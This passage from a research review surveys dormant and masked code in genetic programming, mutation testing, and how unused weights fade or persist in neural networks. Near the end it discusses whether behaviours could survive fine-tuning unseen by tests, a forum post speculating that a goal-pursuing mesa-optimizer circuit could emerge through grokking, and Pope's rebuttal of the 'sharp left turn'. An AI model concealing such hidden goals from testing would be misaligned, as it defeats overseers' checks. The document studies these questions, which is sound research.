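So unbiased random sampling should succeed about 78% of the time. Collins also tried a simple random sampler whose formulas had no inactive parts, and calculated that it would succeed more than 99% of the time. Collins could not reproduce Yu and Miller's 55% success rate.

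Yu and Miller's random sampling failed because it drew random Cartesian programs rather than random formulas. A solution needs at least 11 operations, but a random Cartesian program with 100 nodes most often has only about 10 active ones. The last node takes each input from a random earlier position, on average near node 44, and that node takes its inputs from around node 16, so the connections quickly reach the program's inputs. With 1,000 nodes, the most common number of active nodes rose to 48, and the search succeeded considerably more often. The extra nodes helped here at least partly by making the active part of the program longer.

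The 78% benchmark depends heavily on the limit of 100 operations. About 92% of the formulas up to that limit have exactly 100 operations, and none of these can be a solution. A solution must refer to each of the twelve inputs an odd number of times, which makes the total even, but a formula with 100 operations refers to inputs 101 times. If the limit were 99 operations, the share of solutions would be about 12 times higher, and unbiased sampling would almost always succeed.

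This strengthens Collins's case against Yu and Miller's result, but it also shows why parity is a poor test of drift. On parity, the search has no partial progress to build on, so its success depends mainly on how often it happens to try formulas of a suitable length. Turner points out that Collins's result therefore does not settle whether inactive code helps on problems where scores can improve gradually. Collins suggests that a bias toward short programs might even be useful on such problems, because the search would find small working fragments sooner.

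### Separating drift in inactive nodes from other neutral changes

Turner tested the effect of inactive nodes alone by running the usual search without ever mutating them. Active nodes could still connect to them, and the search still accepted ties. Turner also tested a search that accepted only improvements, and a search with both restrictions. Turner ran each version 50 times on each of seven problems, with 100,000 generations per run, 100 nodes per program and a 3% mutation rate. In the table, lower scores are better.

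| Problem | Usual search | Inactive nodes never mutate | Only improvements accepted | Both restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing two poles | 32,517 | 58,273 | 52,225 | 69,017 |
| 4-bit adder | 352.9 | 400.1 | 698.7 | 745.4 |
| 4-bit multiplier | 301.8 | 314.9 | 402.7 | 410.0 |
| Nguyen 10 (formula fitting) | 0.78 | 1.60 | 1.77 | 4.70 |
| Pagie 1 (formula fitting) | 73.1 | 106.0 | 152.6 | 175.9 |
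| 8-bit parity | 45.1 | 68.2 | 118.0 | 120.8 |
| Tower (formula fitting) | 174,404 | 241,640 | 218,169 | 260,060 |

In *Neutral genetic drift*, Turner and Miller (2015) found that preventing mutation of inactive nodes made the results worse on all seven problems, and the difference was statistically significant on six. Drift in inactive code therefore helped these searches. Turner and Miller conclude that the benefits of this drift add to those of neutral changes in active code.

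The benefit varied a lot between problems. For the adder, freezing the inactive nodes raised the error score by about 47, while refusing ties raised it by 346, so most of the benefit of accepting ties came from something other than inactive nodes. But on the pole-balancing and Tower problems, freezing the inactive nodes hurt performance more than refusing ties did.

Inactive nodes can also change when the search accepts only improvements, because a mutation in an inactive node can accompany a helpful mutation elsewhere. These changes had a smaller effect. Mutating inactive nodes gave better scores on all seven problems (last two columns), but the difference was statistically significant on only five.

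In Turner's experiment, freezing inactive nodes made the results worse, which suggests that the benefit of inactive code comes from changes to it. A frozen inactive node keeps exactly the contents it had when it was last active, so freezing protects old working code from mutation. If the search benefited mainly by reconnecting such code, freezing should have helped or at least done no harm.

Inactive code does not help on every task. Turner discusses an experiment in which Vasicek used a search to make working circuits smaller, and preventing neutral changes made no difference. Vasicek's rules also prevented active gates from connecting to inactive ones, so the search did well without using inactive gates. Turner argues that the result is weak evidence about other tasks, because connecting an inactive gate often makes a circuit larger at first, and Vasicek's score penalized larger circuits.

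### Neutral changes to working code

Drift can also help in code that is already active. In each generation, Atkinson and colleagues' system rewrote part of the surviving circuit using a rule of logic that guarantees the same outputs, rather than waiting for mutation to produce neutral changes.

For example, one rule replaces NOT (a AND b) with (NOT a) OR (NOT b). The two forms compute the same function, but a single mutation can lead to different functions from each. In the new form, redirecting one connection to bypass the first NOT produces a OR (NOT b). No single change to the two gates in the original form can produce that.

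Atkinson and colleagues tested four sets of rules on 12 circuit problems, with 100 runs per problem. Their two best sets each sped up the search on 11 of the 12. For a 3-bit adder, the median number of evaluations fell from about 743,000 to 187,000.

The faster searches had less inactive code, because the rules tended to make the active part larger. This is evidence against the idea that more inactive code is always better, although Atkinson and colleagues suggest inactive code may still be useful when a search has no other source of neutral changes.

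Growth in circuit size alone does not explain the improvement. On two adder problems, the search with one of the best sets of rules did about as well with 50 nodes as with 100, and worse with 150. The rules needed some inactive nodes, but only as spare space. When a rewritten piece required extra gates, the system took over inactive nodes and replaced their contents.

### Storing working code in an inactive region

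Atkinson, Plump and Stepney (2020), in *Horizontal gene transfer for recombining graphs*, deliberately stored working code where it would have no immediate effect. Their system evolves several programs side by side and sometimes copies the entire active part of one into the inactive part of another, deleting inactive nodes at random if it needs more space. The transfer doesn't change either program's score, but a later mutation may connect some or all of the copied code to the active part.

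The system never copies code into the best program, so the inactive nodes in that program can drift without interruption. It can copy code from any program, but it is more likely to copy from better ones. This copying improved the search both when it fitted formulas to data and when it evolved neural networks.

This is good evidence that a store of working code can help a search, but the code was copied from another program rather than produced by ordinary evolution in the recipient. It could therefore contain something the recipient had never had. Better results do not show whether mutations activated the copied code while it was still intact or after it had changed.

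### Old code returning or new code forming

Most of these experiments measured how well a search performed. Miller and Thomson counted solved runs, Turner compared scores, and Atkinson and colleagues counted evaluations in their circuit experiments. Such results can show that neutral changes help, but not how often inactive code became active or where that code came from.

Turner, citing Goldman and Punch, reports that inactive nodes rarely become active again before a mutation has changed them, but gives no figure. This should be rare because inactive nodes accumulate mutations. Suppose each of a node's three entries has a 3% chance of mutating every time a new program replaces its parent. After ten replacements, an inactive node has a 40% chance of being unchanged, and a block of five inactive nodes has about a 1% chance of being entirely unchanged.

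Nodes can stay inactive for much longer than that. *Weighted Mutation of Connections To Mitigate Search Space Limitations* (Cui, Pätzel and colleagues, 2023) studied a version of the method that lets nodes connect in any order, as long as they do not form a loop. Most nodes in this version become active at least once. On one logic problem, nodes were inactive for an average of 1,100 out of 22,000 steps. Some were active almost all the time and others only occasionally.

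Cui and colleagues then made mutations more likely to connect nodes that had been inactive for a long time. Nodes became active sooner, but when programs had the same number of nodes, the effect on how quickly the search found a solution was unclear. The main benefit was that programs needed fewer nodes to perform equally well.

Evidence also suggests that a search can do well without preserving the contents of inactive nodes. *Refining mutation variants in Cartesian genetic programming* (Cui, Margraf and Hähner, 2022) describes an experiment by Kaufmann and Kalkreuth that mutated every inactive node at each step. The search improved, even though this quickly destroys old code. However, Turner cites an earlier experiment by Goldman and Punch in which extra mutation of inactive code did not help, so the effect may depend on the setup.

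Overall, the evidence favors unused code becoming active after it has drifted, rather than old code returning intact. The support for drift is mostly statistical, such as the significant differences Turner found on six of seven problems. Cases where someone followed a particular piece of code are harder to find. *Emergence of Algorithmic Languages in Genetic Systems* comes close, describing an unused block that often drifted into a useful form.

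Unused code might return to use intact more often if the task kept changing. A program could stop using some code when the task changed, then need it again when the old task came back. Turner raises this possibility but calls it speculative. Even then, the old code would have to survive mutation while it was inactive.

*Evolutionary regain of lost gene circuit function* (Kheir Gouda, Manhart and Balázsi, 2019) showed that yeast can regain a lost function. The study started with seven strains carrying an artificial gene circuit that earlier mutations had damaged. A working circuit made the cells resistant to a drug, so the researchers grew the strains with the drug to favor cells that regained this function. Strains whose circuits had stopped working completely became resistant in other ways and never regained high circuit activity. Some strains with less severe damage did regain it, through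 mutations elsewhere in the genome that raised the circuit's baseline activity, so a damaged part can start working again without being repaired itself.

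## Fault-injection experiments on changes that tests cannot see

Jackson found dormant code by recording which nodes ran, but this method misses masked code, which runs without affecting the output. Researchers look for masked code by fault injection, in which they change something inside a program and check whether the output changes.

Software engineers use a form of fault injection called mutation testing to find out how good their tests are. A tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, such as `<` replaced by `<=`, and runs the program's tests on every copy. The altered copies are called mutants, and a mutant that passes all the tests is said to survive.

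### Execution, infection and propagation

A test can reveal a fault only if three things happen. The test must run the faulty code (execution). The fault must then change the program's state, meaning the values it holds in memory (infection). Finally, that change must reach an output that the test checks (propagation). Some researchers treat the check as a fourth condition.

*Formal Analysis of Reachability, Infection and Propagation Conditions in Mutation Testing* (2024) works out these conditions for a program that returns the smaller of two numbers, A and B. The program can be written in three lines:

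1. Set the result to A.
2. If B < A, set the result to B.
3. Return the result.

Suppose a fault makes line 1 set the result to B. Every test runs this line, but the fault changes the state only if A and B differ. If B is smaller, line 2 sets the result to B anyway, so the final answer is still correct. Only a test with B greater than A can reveal the fault. If A and B are digits from 0 to 9, all 100 combinations run the faulty line, but the fault changes the state in only 90 of them and causes a wrong answer in only 45.

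### How changes fade inside deep programs

Langdon (2022), in *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming*, measured masking in ten program trees evolved to produce the first 20 Fibonacci numbers. The search ran for 1,000 generations with no size limit, and the final trees had between 771 and 131,159 nodes. Five of them got all 20 numbers right.

Langdon replaced the value computed at every node in every tree with a random 32-bit integer and checked whether the program's output changed. Running 20 tests for each of the 487,186 nodes gave 9,743,720 injections. About 99.7% had no effect on the output. Adding 1 to each value instead of randomizing it gave almost the same result.

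Most of the nodes that could affect the output were within four to nine levels of the root, the node that produces the program's answer. The chance that a change was still present d levels further up the tree fell exponentially with d, between e^(−d/3) and e^(−d/5) depending on the tree. The table gives the chance that a change reaches the output from each of three depths.

| Levels below the output | Fastest decay, e^(−d/3) | Slowest decay, e^(−d/5) |
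|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19% | 37% |
| 15 | 0.7% | 5% |
| 30 | 0.005% | 0.25% |

At these rates, running a hundred times as many tests would let a tester detect changes only about 14 to 23 levels deeper, even if every test gave independent information. The gain would probably be smaller in these trees, because changes faded in nearly the same way on every test.

Langdon attributes this failed disruption propagation to information loss. For example, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 both give 8, and you can't tell from the 8 which pair was added. A 32-bit addition takes in up to 64 bits of information and outputs at most 32. If the original and altered programs compute the same value at some node on the way to the root, all the values above that node are the same too.

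But information loss does not hide every change. If one input to a whole-number addition changes and the other does not, the sum always changes. Langdon looked at the cases where the effect of adding 1 stopped at the same node on all 20 tests, and none of them stopped at an addition or subtraction. About 20% stopped at a multiplication by zero. The rest stopped at a function that looks up the program's answer to an earlier test. This function returns a default value if the requested test number is invalid, so changing one invalid number to another makes no difference.

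This lookup function could also unmask code later. The tests are numbered 0 to 19, so a request for the answer to test 25 is always invalid and returns the default. If the same program continued to the 27th Fibonacci number, the request would become valid, and the code that computed the 25 could then affect the output. The 99.7% figure therefore includes both nodes that can never affect the output and nodes that might affect it later in the sequence.

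Similar masking occurs without evolution, which might have made these trees unusually robust because padding protects programs from crossover. In *Dissipative Polynomials*, Langdon, Petke and Clark (2021) generated ten random expressions, each with 12,500 additions and multiplications, and replaced a random piece of each one. Nine of the ten changes had no effect on any of 1,001 tests. The tenth, which was the closest to the root at 47 levels down, altered 26 results by tiny amounts.

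Here, rounding hid the changes. A 32-bit number near 1 is accurate to about seven decimal places, so adding either 0.000000001 or 0.000000002 to 1 gives exactly 1. Rounding took longer to hide a change than the lookups and zeros in the Fibonacci programs did. In one expression, the researchers replaced an x with a formula of 67 nodes, which changed the value at that point on 1,000 of the 1,001 tests. Nine levels up, 205 tests gave the same value as before, but all 1,001 did so only after 113 operations. *Deep Genetic Programming Trees are Robust* (2022) extended the experiment to expressions with 750,000 operations and 1,501 tests, and deep changes still rarely mattered.

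### Random changes to ordinary software

Most human-written software is much less tangled than evolved trees, but it also tolerates many random changes. In *Software mutational robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2013) deleted, copied or swapped pieces of code in 22 programs, including widely used ones such as grep and bzip2. They changed only code that the tests ran, so dormant code could not inflate the result. On average, 36.8% of the mutated versions passed every test, and the lowest figure for any program was 21.2%.

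Weak tests do not fully explain why mutants survive. In four sorting programs whose tests ran all of the code, 26.7% of mutants still survived. The figure was 29.8% for a set of benchmark programs with thousands of tests each, and 43.7% for everyday programs whose tests ran only about 38% of the code on average.

The link with coverage is weak partly because the experiment mutated only code that the tests ran. The choice of tests could still make a large difference to the result for a single program. For the audio encoder oggenc, replacing a set of 10 tests with a different set of 40 raised the share of surviving assembly-code mutants from 22% to 72%. The larger set ran more of the program, which exposed more code to mutation, so better coverage did not mean that the tests caught a larger share of the changes.

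The depth of a change also matters in ordinary software. Langdon (2024), in *Deep Mutations have Little Impact*, mutated an image-processing program written in C, and more than 53% of the mutants compiled and produced the same output as the original. Apart from mutations that triggered the program's own error checks, almost none of those more than 30 nested function calls deep affected the output, even when they changed the program's state.

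### Where tests lose track of a fault

A surviving mutant may have failed at any of the three conditions. To find out which, Du, Palepu and Jones (2024), in *Ripples of a Mutation*, ran 43,577 mutants of ten Java projects through more than 1.1 million test runs. They compared each run with the original program when the altered method (a named block of code) first finished and again when the test finished. They also recorded whether the test failed.

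| Stage | Share of runs from the previous stage |
|---|---|
| The state differed when the altered method finished | 64–94% |
| A difference was still present when the test finished | 85–93% |
| The test failed | 60–95% in nine projects, about 29% in the tenth |

Changes were far more likely to spread in these projects than in Langdon's trees. One reason is that Du and colleagues counted a change as spreading if it affected anything the test could access, while each tree had a single output. They also looked for infection only at the end of a method, so they did not count a change that disappeared inside the method as an infection. Many of the faults were also easy to detect, because in 25 to 53% of failing runs the altered method ended abnormally, for instance by throwing an error.

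Reversing a condition infected the program's state in 80% of runs, but shifting its boundary, for example from < to <=, did so in only 29%. A boundary change has no effect unless a test uses a value exactly on the boundary.

On average, 41% of surviving mutants caused a difference that the test code could access but did not check. Developers could detect these mutants by adding checks to existing tests, without new inputs.

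There is some evidence that real bugs are masked less often than mutations are. *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues, 2020) examined 386 bugs that developers had fixed. At the level of individual methods, it found no case where a real bug changed the state without affecting the output, although some mutations of the same code did. The bugs often affected the returned value directly, or the steps between the bug and the output did not discard information.

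This result probably understates masking, because the collection contains bugs that developers fixed, and they were unlikely to notice a bug that had never affected an output. The study also looked at individual methods, where a change passes through less code that could mask it.

### What code coverage leaves out

Code coverage is the share of a program's code that its tests run. Low coverage is a clear warning, because much of the code is dormant on those tests. But full coverage shows only that the tests run all the code, not that a fault in it would corrupt the program's state (infection) or that the corruption would reach the output (propagation).

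In the program that returns the smaller number, a single test with A = 5 and B = 3 runs all three lines, giving 100% coverage, and checks the program's only output. But line 2 overwrites the value from line 1, so the test gives no information about whether line 1 is correct.

Tests often do not check the right thing. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) describes a function that creates an empty buffer, copies text into it and returns it. The test runs every line but only checks that the function returned a buffer, so it still passes if someone deletes the line that copies the text.

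Schulte and colleagues found that about 27% of source-code mutants of a bubble sort program survived tests that checked whether the output was in order. When the tests only required the program to compile and run without crashing, 84.8% survived.

Some checks cannot fail because the expected value changes along with the fault, a problem that *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) calls anchoring. For example, a test might calculate the expected tax on a purchase using the program's own tax rate. If the rate is wrong, the program's answer and the expected answer will be wrong by the same amount. The researchers first blamed missed faults on the distance between the fault and the check, but dropped this explanation partly because one of their comparisons kept that distance the same.

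Weak checks are also common in some machine-learning research code. In *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software* (2026), the projects' own tests caught none of six injected faults, and their documented examples caught one of eleven. Many of the checks only required the program to finish running, but the sample is too small to show that this is why the faults went undetected.

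### Harmless changes and hidden differences

Masking makes programs more robust, and many changes that survive testing are harmless. Schulte and colleagues inspected 35 surviving mutants of bubble sort by hand and found that all still sorted correctly. Twelve changed only the spacing of the output, and ten changed internal values that had no further effect. When Petrović and colleagues' system first reported mutants to developers at Google, the developers judged 85% of them unproductive, meaning that the change made no difference or was not worth a test. One such mutant changed how much memory a program reserved in advance for a list.

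Programs that pass the same tests can behave differently on other inputs. Schulte and colleagues planted a bug in each of 11 programs, then generated 5,000 randomly changed versions (mutants) of each program, all of which passed the existing tests. They then ran the mutants on a held-out test for the bug. In eight of the programs, at least one mutant passed, so a random change had repaired a bug that the existing tests could not detect. Those tests would also have missed a random change that introduced such a bug.

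These differences can also accumulate. Starting with a short sorting program, Schulte and colleagues applied one random mutation after another and kept only versions that still passed the tests. They produced 100 versions, each 250 mutations away from the original. The later versions tolerated further mutations better than the original, even when the researchers did not allow the program to grow.

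In *Latent Mutants*, Sohn, Soremekun and Papadakis (2025) studied how often an undetected fault is later exposed. They took 10,383 surviving mutants from 13 Java projects and carried each one forward through later versions of its project. Within a year, developers had overwritten or deleted the affected code in 48% of cases. Tests had exposed 3.5% of the mutants, after 104 days on average, and the rest were still undetected.

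Of the 364 mutants that tests exposed, 334 were on lines that nobody had changed in the meantime. New tests or changes to other code revealed them. The 3.5% figure leaves out mutants that took more than a year to expose, which were about 43% of all those that tests eventually caught. It also counts only faults that made a test fail, so it does not measure how many of the others would have caused problems for users.

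## What theory says about unused parts under gradient descent

How far the findings on evolved programs apply to neural networks depends on which causes of unused code also operate in gradient descent.

### Causes that do not carry over

Ordinary training never swaps pieces between networks, so useless neurons cannot multiply by protecting useful ones from crossover. Removal bias is also absent, because it requires an operation that replaces pieces of varying size. The counting argument does not lead to growth either, because developers fix the number of weights before training. In this respect a neural network resembles a Cartesian program, which hardly bloats but can still contain many inactive nodes.

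One evolutionary method keeps a single network, makes small random changes to its weights, and accepts or rejects each change with a probability that depends on the loss. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) shows that this method approximates gradient descent with added noise, and that the match becomes exact only in the limit of vanishingly small changes.

Even this method treats unused parts differently from ordinary training, because its random changes reach every weight. In ordinary training, the randomness comes from which examples the software picks for each step, so it cannot cause drift in a weight that doesn't affect the output on any of them. The closest match to ordinary training in genetic programming is Turner's search in which inactive nodes never mutated, and it did worse than the usual search.

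### Parts that get no gradient

The masked neuron outputs max(0, z), and z is well below zero on every training example. Its outgoing weights get no gradient, and neither do its incoming weights, because a small change to the incoming weights leaves z negative. Training cannot improve or repair the neuron unless changes in earlier layers happen to push z above zero.

A part that currently does nothing can still get a gradient. Suppose the 0 in the program (MULT 0 (ADD X X)) becomes an adjustable weight a that starts at 0, and the task is to output 2X. The addition has no effect at first, but raising a slightly would lower the loss, so gradient descent raises it on the first step. In genetic programming, a mutation would have to change the right node by chance.

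If the training task needs code that lacks only a connection of this kind, training should therefore connect it soon. Otherwise the code can stay disconnected, and later fine-tuning on a task that needs it could connect it quickly.

*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) analyzes what happens to unused features when a network is trained on a new task. A feature is a pattern in the input that the network represents, such as a curved edge in an image. In the paper's simplified model, features that never occur in the new task get no gradient and stay unchanged. Weight decay, however, weakens a feature whether or not the task uses it.

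### How fast weight decay erases an unused weight

AdamW, a common training method for language models, multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate (the step size) and λ is the decay setting. If a weight w₀ gets no gradient for N steps and both settings stay constant, what remains of it is

w₀ · (1 − ηλ)ᴺ ≈ w₀ · e^(−ηλN)

*Straight to Zero* (2025) gives 0.1 as the typical value of λ in language-model training. The table combines that value with plausible learning rates and run lengths, so its figures are illustrative and were not measured on any particular model.

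| Stage | Learning rate | Steps | ηλN | Share of the weight left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, constant rate | 0.0003 | 500,000 | 15 | 0.00003% |
| Pretraining, rate falling steadily to zero | 0.0003 to 0 | 500,000 | 7.5 | 0.06% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.00001 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 99.9% |

Over a long pretraining run, weight decay tends to erase parts of the model that the training data never activate. A short fine-tuning run leaves them nearly intact, so if developers fine-tune a model to remove a behavior but their examples never activate it, weight decay alone will hardly weaken it.

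A part's effect can shrink faster than its weights. A signal that passes through two successive unused weights depends on their product, so in the first row it would shrink to e⁻³⁰ of its original size instead of e⁻¹⁵. Fine-tuning would still remove only about 0.2% of the signal.

A longer run does not necessarily shrink unused weights more, because developers can adjust the decay. The quantity 1/(ηλ) is roughly the number of steps over which past updates still count, about 33,000 in the first row. *Power Lines* (2025) cites earlier work on image tasks in which the best span, measured in passes through the data, stayed stable as models and datasets grew. Developers who kept the span fixed in passes would use weaker decay on a larger dataset, so an unused weight would shrink by the same factor in a long run as in a short one with the same number of passes.

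Language models provide a natural test of the formula. They split text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and many models have a separate row of input weights for each token. If a token never appears in the training data, its row goes unused during training. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) found that these rows were close to zero in OLMo v1.7, whose developers applied weight decay to them, but not in OLMo v1, which had no weight decay, or in the Pythia models, whose developers applied decay only to the weights in use at each training step.

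This is good evidence that weight decay, rather than something else about training, erases unused weights. It also shows that the outcome depends on small choices in the training software. Output weights behave differently because they affect the prediction at every step. Training constantly pushes down the output for a token that is never the right answer, so the token's output row keeps getting a gradient even though its input row gets none.

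*How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) applies the same multiplication to real learning-rate schedules. By the end of training, the direct contribution of updates from the first 40% of the run had decayed to about zero in OLMo-7B. In Llama 3 405B, the same was true of the first 10%, assuming a decay setting of 0.1. But a 124-million-parameter model kept some trace of its random starting weights.

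Measured forgetting was faster than these figures suggest. The researchers inserted benchmark questions into the training data and tracked how much the advantage on those questions faded. In OLMo-7B, seeing the questions four times raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, and 87% of that gain disappeared during the next 13% of the remaining training. Forgetting occurred even without weight decay, so new data must also overwrite old learning. A small model kept some of the advantage when it trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens instead of new text.

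The claim that fine-tuning leaves unused parts intact also fails where fine-tuning overwrites them. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) found that changing the weight decay during fine-tuning had a minimal and noisy effect on the loss, as the table suggests. But *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) found that fine-tuning can cause forgetting by shifting a model's features. Forgetting was worse when fine-tuning started from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) made after the pretraining learning rate had dropped. The 99.9% figure therefore applies only to weights that the fine-tuning examples don't change.

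### Functions that the data use rarely

Many functions are used rarely rather than never. The training loss is an average over examples, so if only a fraction p of them use a function, its average gradient is p times what it would be if they all did, but weight decay acts on every step regardless of p.

Gao, Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Learning Under Forgetting*, solved a simple version of this contest. Each function has its own weight w and a target value θ. When an example uses the function, w moves a fraction η of the way to θ. At every step, w also shrinks by a fraction d. The two effects balance when the average gain, about ηp(θ − w), equals the loss, about dw. This gives

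w / θ ≈ ηp / (ηp + d)

Gao and colleagues simulated 10,000 such weights with η = 0.2 and a 1.5% reduction every 32 updates, or about 0.047% per update. With those values, the formula gives the following long-run strengths.

| Share of examples that use the function | Strength relative to target |
|---|---|
| 10% | 98% |
| 1% | 81% |
| 0.1% | 30% |
| 0.01% | 4% |

There is no sharp cutoff, so training can partly maintain a function that tests are likely to miss. A function used on 0.1% of inputs keeps 30% of its full strength here, but 300 random tests have a 74% chance of missing it entirely.

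The formula assumes constant rates and a separate weight for each function, and neither assumption holds in a large model. AdamW also changes the result because it divides each weight's update by the root mean square of its recent gradients. If a weight gets a gradient g on a fraction p of steps and zero otherwise, the average gradient is pg but the root mean square is √p · g, so the average update is proportional to √p instead of p. For a function used on one step in 10,000, the average update is a hundredth of what it would be if the function were used on every step, instead of a ten-thousandth. Rare functions should therefore survive better than the table suggests.

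Gao and colleagues also trained a small network with AdamW on 512 associations, some much rarer than others. The network kept fewer of the rare ones as decay increased, and showing them more often helped most when decay was moderate. The simple formula did not fit these results, and it predicted them less well than a rule that used only the decay rate, not how often each association appeared.

Another experiment varied whether extra practice on a chosen group of associations came early or late in training, while keeping each association's total number of appearances the same across runs. At one decay setting, the network retained 23% of that group after early practice and more than 99% after late practice. An ability that a model practices only early in pretraining is therefore more likely to fade than one it practices near the end. These runs used much stronger decay than language models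 do (1.2% per step, compared with 0.003% in the pretraining illustration).

### Features that share neurons

The calculations so far mostly treat each function as if it had its own weights. But networks often represent more features than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition. Each feature is then a combination of neuron activities, and these combinations overlap. One weight helps to represent several features, so training on examples that never use a rare feature can still change the weights that feature depends on.

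When Gao and colleagues extended their formula to shared weights in a linear model, they found that whether a direction (a particular combination of weights) survived depended on how much the data as a whole supported it, not on how often any single function appeared. A model could therefore keep an ability it almost never uses if that ability is made of parts that common tasks maintain.

Sharing can also damage a rare feature. Masip and colleagues use a measure of how cleanly a network represents a feature, which equals 1 when the feature overlaps with no other. If a common feature is the vector (1, 0) and a rare one is (0.6, 0.8), the measure is 0.74 for both. If weight decay then halves the rare feature while training maintains the common one, the measure falls to 0.41 for the rare feature and rises to 0.92 for the common one. The rare feature is then both weaker and harder to read. If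 the two did not overlap, halving the rare one would leave its measure at 1, and later training could restore the feature just by amplifying it.

It is unclear how much rare features share weights with common ones in real language models. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) removed weights from several models and found that rarely active features survived better than common ones in nearly all of 17 conditions. The paper suggests this is because rare features rely on weights with less overlap. If so, training on common tasks would disturb rare features less, but also do less to maintain them against weight decay. This is only indirect evidence, because the study removed weights rather than training them.

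### Drift and collapse under noisy training

The random choice of examples also moves the weights in ways that do not improve the loss. Many settings of the weights can give the same outputs, so the loss is flat in some directions and the weights can drift along them. In a small network in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026), large gradient noise aligned many neurons until the network had effectively only four, and the solution then kept drifting. This is less like the drift of inactive nodes than like neutral drift in working code, such as the rewriting of active circuits in Atkinson and colleagues' experiments.

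The noise also pushes networks toward simpler forms. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) studies two states that training cannot leave once a network is exactly in them. In one, all the weights into and out of a neuron are zero. In the other, two neurons in the same layer have identical weights, so they always get identical updates.

Noise can pull a network toward such a state even when the training loss favors moving away, because the noise shrinks as the network approaches the state, so random changes act like multiplication. Suppose each step multiplies a weight by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor is 1.05, so the average weight grows. But one step of each kind multiplies the weight by 0.9, and after 100 steps a typical weight has fallen to about 0.5% of its starting value. In the continuous version of this process, with growth rate μ and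 noise level ζ, the weight collapses to zero if μ is less than ζ²/2.

Chen and colleagues found large groups of nearly identical neurons in two trained image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. Higher learning rates generally left fewer distinct neurons, as the theory predicts, but the effect of the number of examples per step was more complicated.

Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization*, argue that neurons merge in sudden steps, sometimes in whole groups, and that under AdamW, weight decay adds to the pull toward merging. In a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models), the condition they derived for this pull held at only 50 to 62% of the checkpoints they examined. They leave tests of large-scale training to future work.

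Collapse produces spare neurons that contain no hidden functions. A neuron whose weights are all zero does nothing on any input, and a duplicate computes only what another neuron already computes. In this respect, noisy training makes networks less like bloated evolved programs, whose unused parts can contain elaborate code.

Nearly identical neurons can also be hard to put to new use. In *Rare Gate Disagreements Can Limit Plasticity*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two neurons on a task that made them alike and then on one that required them to differ. Only inputs that activated exactly one of the two neurons could push them apart. The chance of drawing such an input was δ/π, where δ is the angle between the neurons' incoming weights. Weight decay shrank that angle exponentially during the first task.

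In one example, the first task lasted long enough to shrink the angle by a factor of roughly e²⁰, or 500 million. An idealized version of training, using the exact average over all inputs, then separated the neurons quickly. In four runs of ordinary training, none of the sampled inputs would separate the neurons, so they stayed together. For the same reason, random tests miss a branch that few inputs reach. Ordinary training did separate the neurons when the first task was short and the steps were small enough.

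### Circuits that form before accuracy changes

In grokking, a network first memorizes its training examples and does poorly on new ones. Long afterward, its accuracy on new examples suddenly jumps. *Mesa-Optimizers via Grokking*, a forum post, describes an explanation by Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum, who studied networks trained on arithmetic. In their account, memorizing is easy to learn one change at a time, while a general method needs several parts of the network to work together. Once further memorizing brings little benefit, pressures such as weight decay favor the general method because it is simpler.

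A general circuit (a group of weights that together carry out a method) can be well developed before it changes any answer. For example, suppose a new question has two possible answers. The memorizing part of the network adds 5 points to the wrong answer's score, and the general circuit adds g points to the right answer's score. The usual formula for turning scores into probabilities gives the right answer a probability of 1/(1 + e^(5−g)). As g increases from 0 to 4, this probability rises from 0.7% to 27%, but the network still outputs the wrong answer. At g = 6, the probability is 73% and the network outputs the right answer.

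A tester who only counts correct answers would see no progress until g passed 5, but one who recorded the probabilities would see it much earlier. Unlike a dead neuron, the circuit affects the loss and gets a gradient throughout.

Ramachandran and Sra studied a transformer trained on modular arithmetic (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock). A measure of structural change in the model peaked three times, at epochs 4,500, 9,500 and 20,000, just before accuracy on new examples jumped. They do not claim that these changes were the only cause of the jump.

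It is unclear how much this applies to language models. *Mesa-Optimizers via Grokking* suggests that large models may be grokking many things at once, so that the separate jumps blend into a smooth curve. It speculates that a circuit that plans toward its own goals could emerge the same way. A commenter on the post replied that the experiments do not supply a mechanism for this because their conditions differ too much from language-model training, but accepted the weaker point that general solutions often need many parts of a network to work together.

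### The dispute over arguing from evolution

Some researchers reject evolution as a guide to AI training. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, responds to the argument that AI abilities could suddenly leap ahead of attempts to control them, as human abilities leapt ahead of what evolution had built into the species. Pope attributes the human leap to an unusual arrangement in which evolution adjusted genes once per generation, while each brain made perhaps a billion learning updates in that time and lost nearly all of that learning at death. Culture then allowed people to pass on what they had learned. AI training discards no comparable amount of learning, so Pope concludes that the human case is no evidence about AI training.

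Pope also objects to treating modern humans as a system trained in one environment and then used in another. People keep learning throughout their lives, so a person who grows up today is more like a new training run in a new environment. Human behavior in the modern world is therefore poor evidence about whether new inputs can activate unused parts of an unchanged program.

These objections do not directly apply to genetic programming, because most of its programs do not learn while they run, and researchers can test an unchanged program on new inputs. But Pope's general standard does apply, which is that an analogy with evolution is only useful if the mechanism behind the evolutionary result is also present in AI training. Crossover and growth in program size played a large part in producing the 93% dormant code in Jackson's ant programs, so by that standard the figure is no reason to expect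 a similar one in a neural network.

Another argument is that gradient descent might build hidden machinery more easily than evolution does. Gradient descent changes all the weights at once, so it could assemble several parts that are useful only together. In evolution, each change usually has to help by itself, or at least do no harm.

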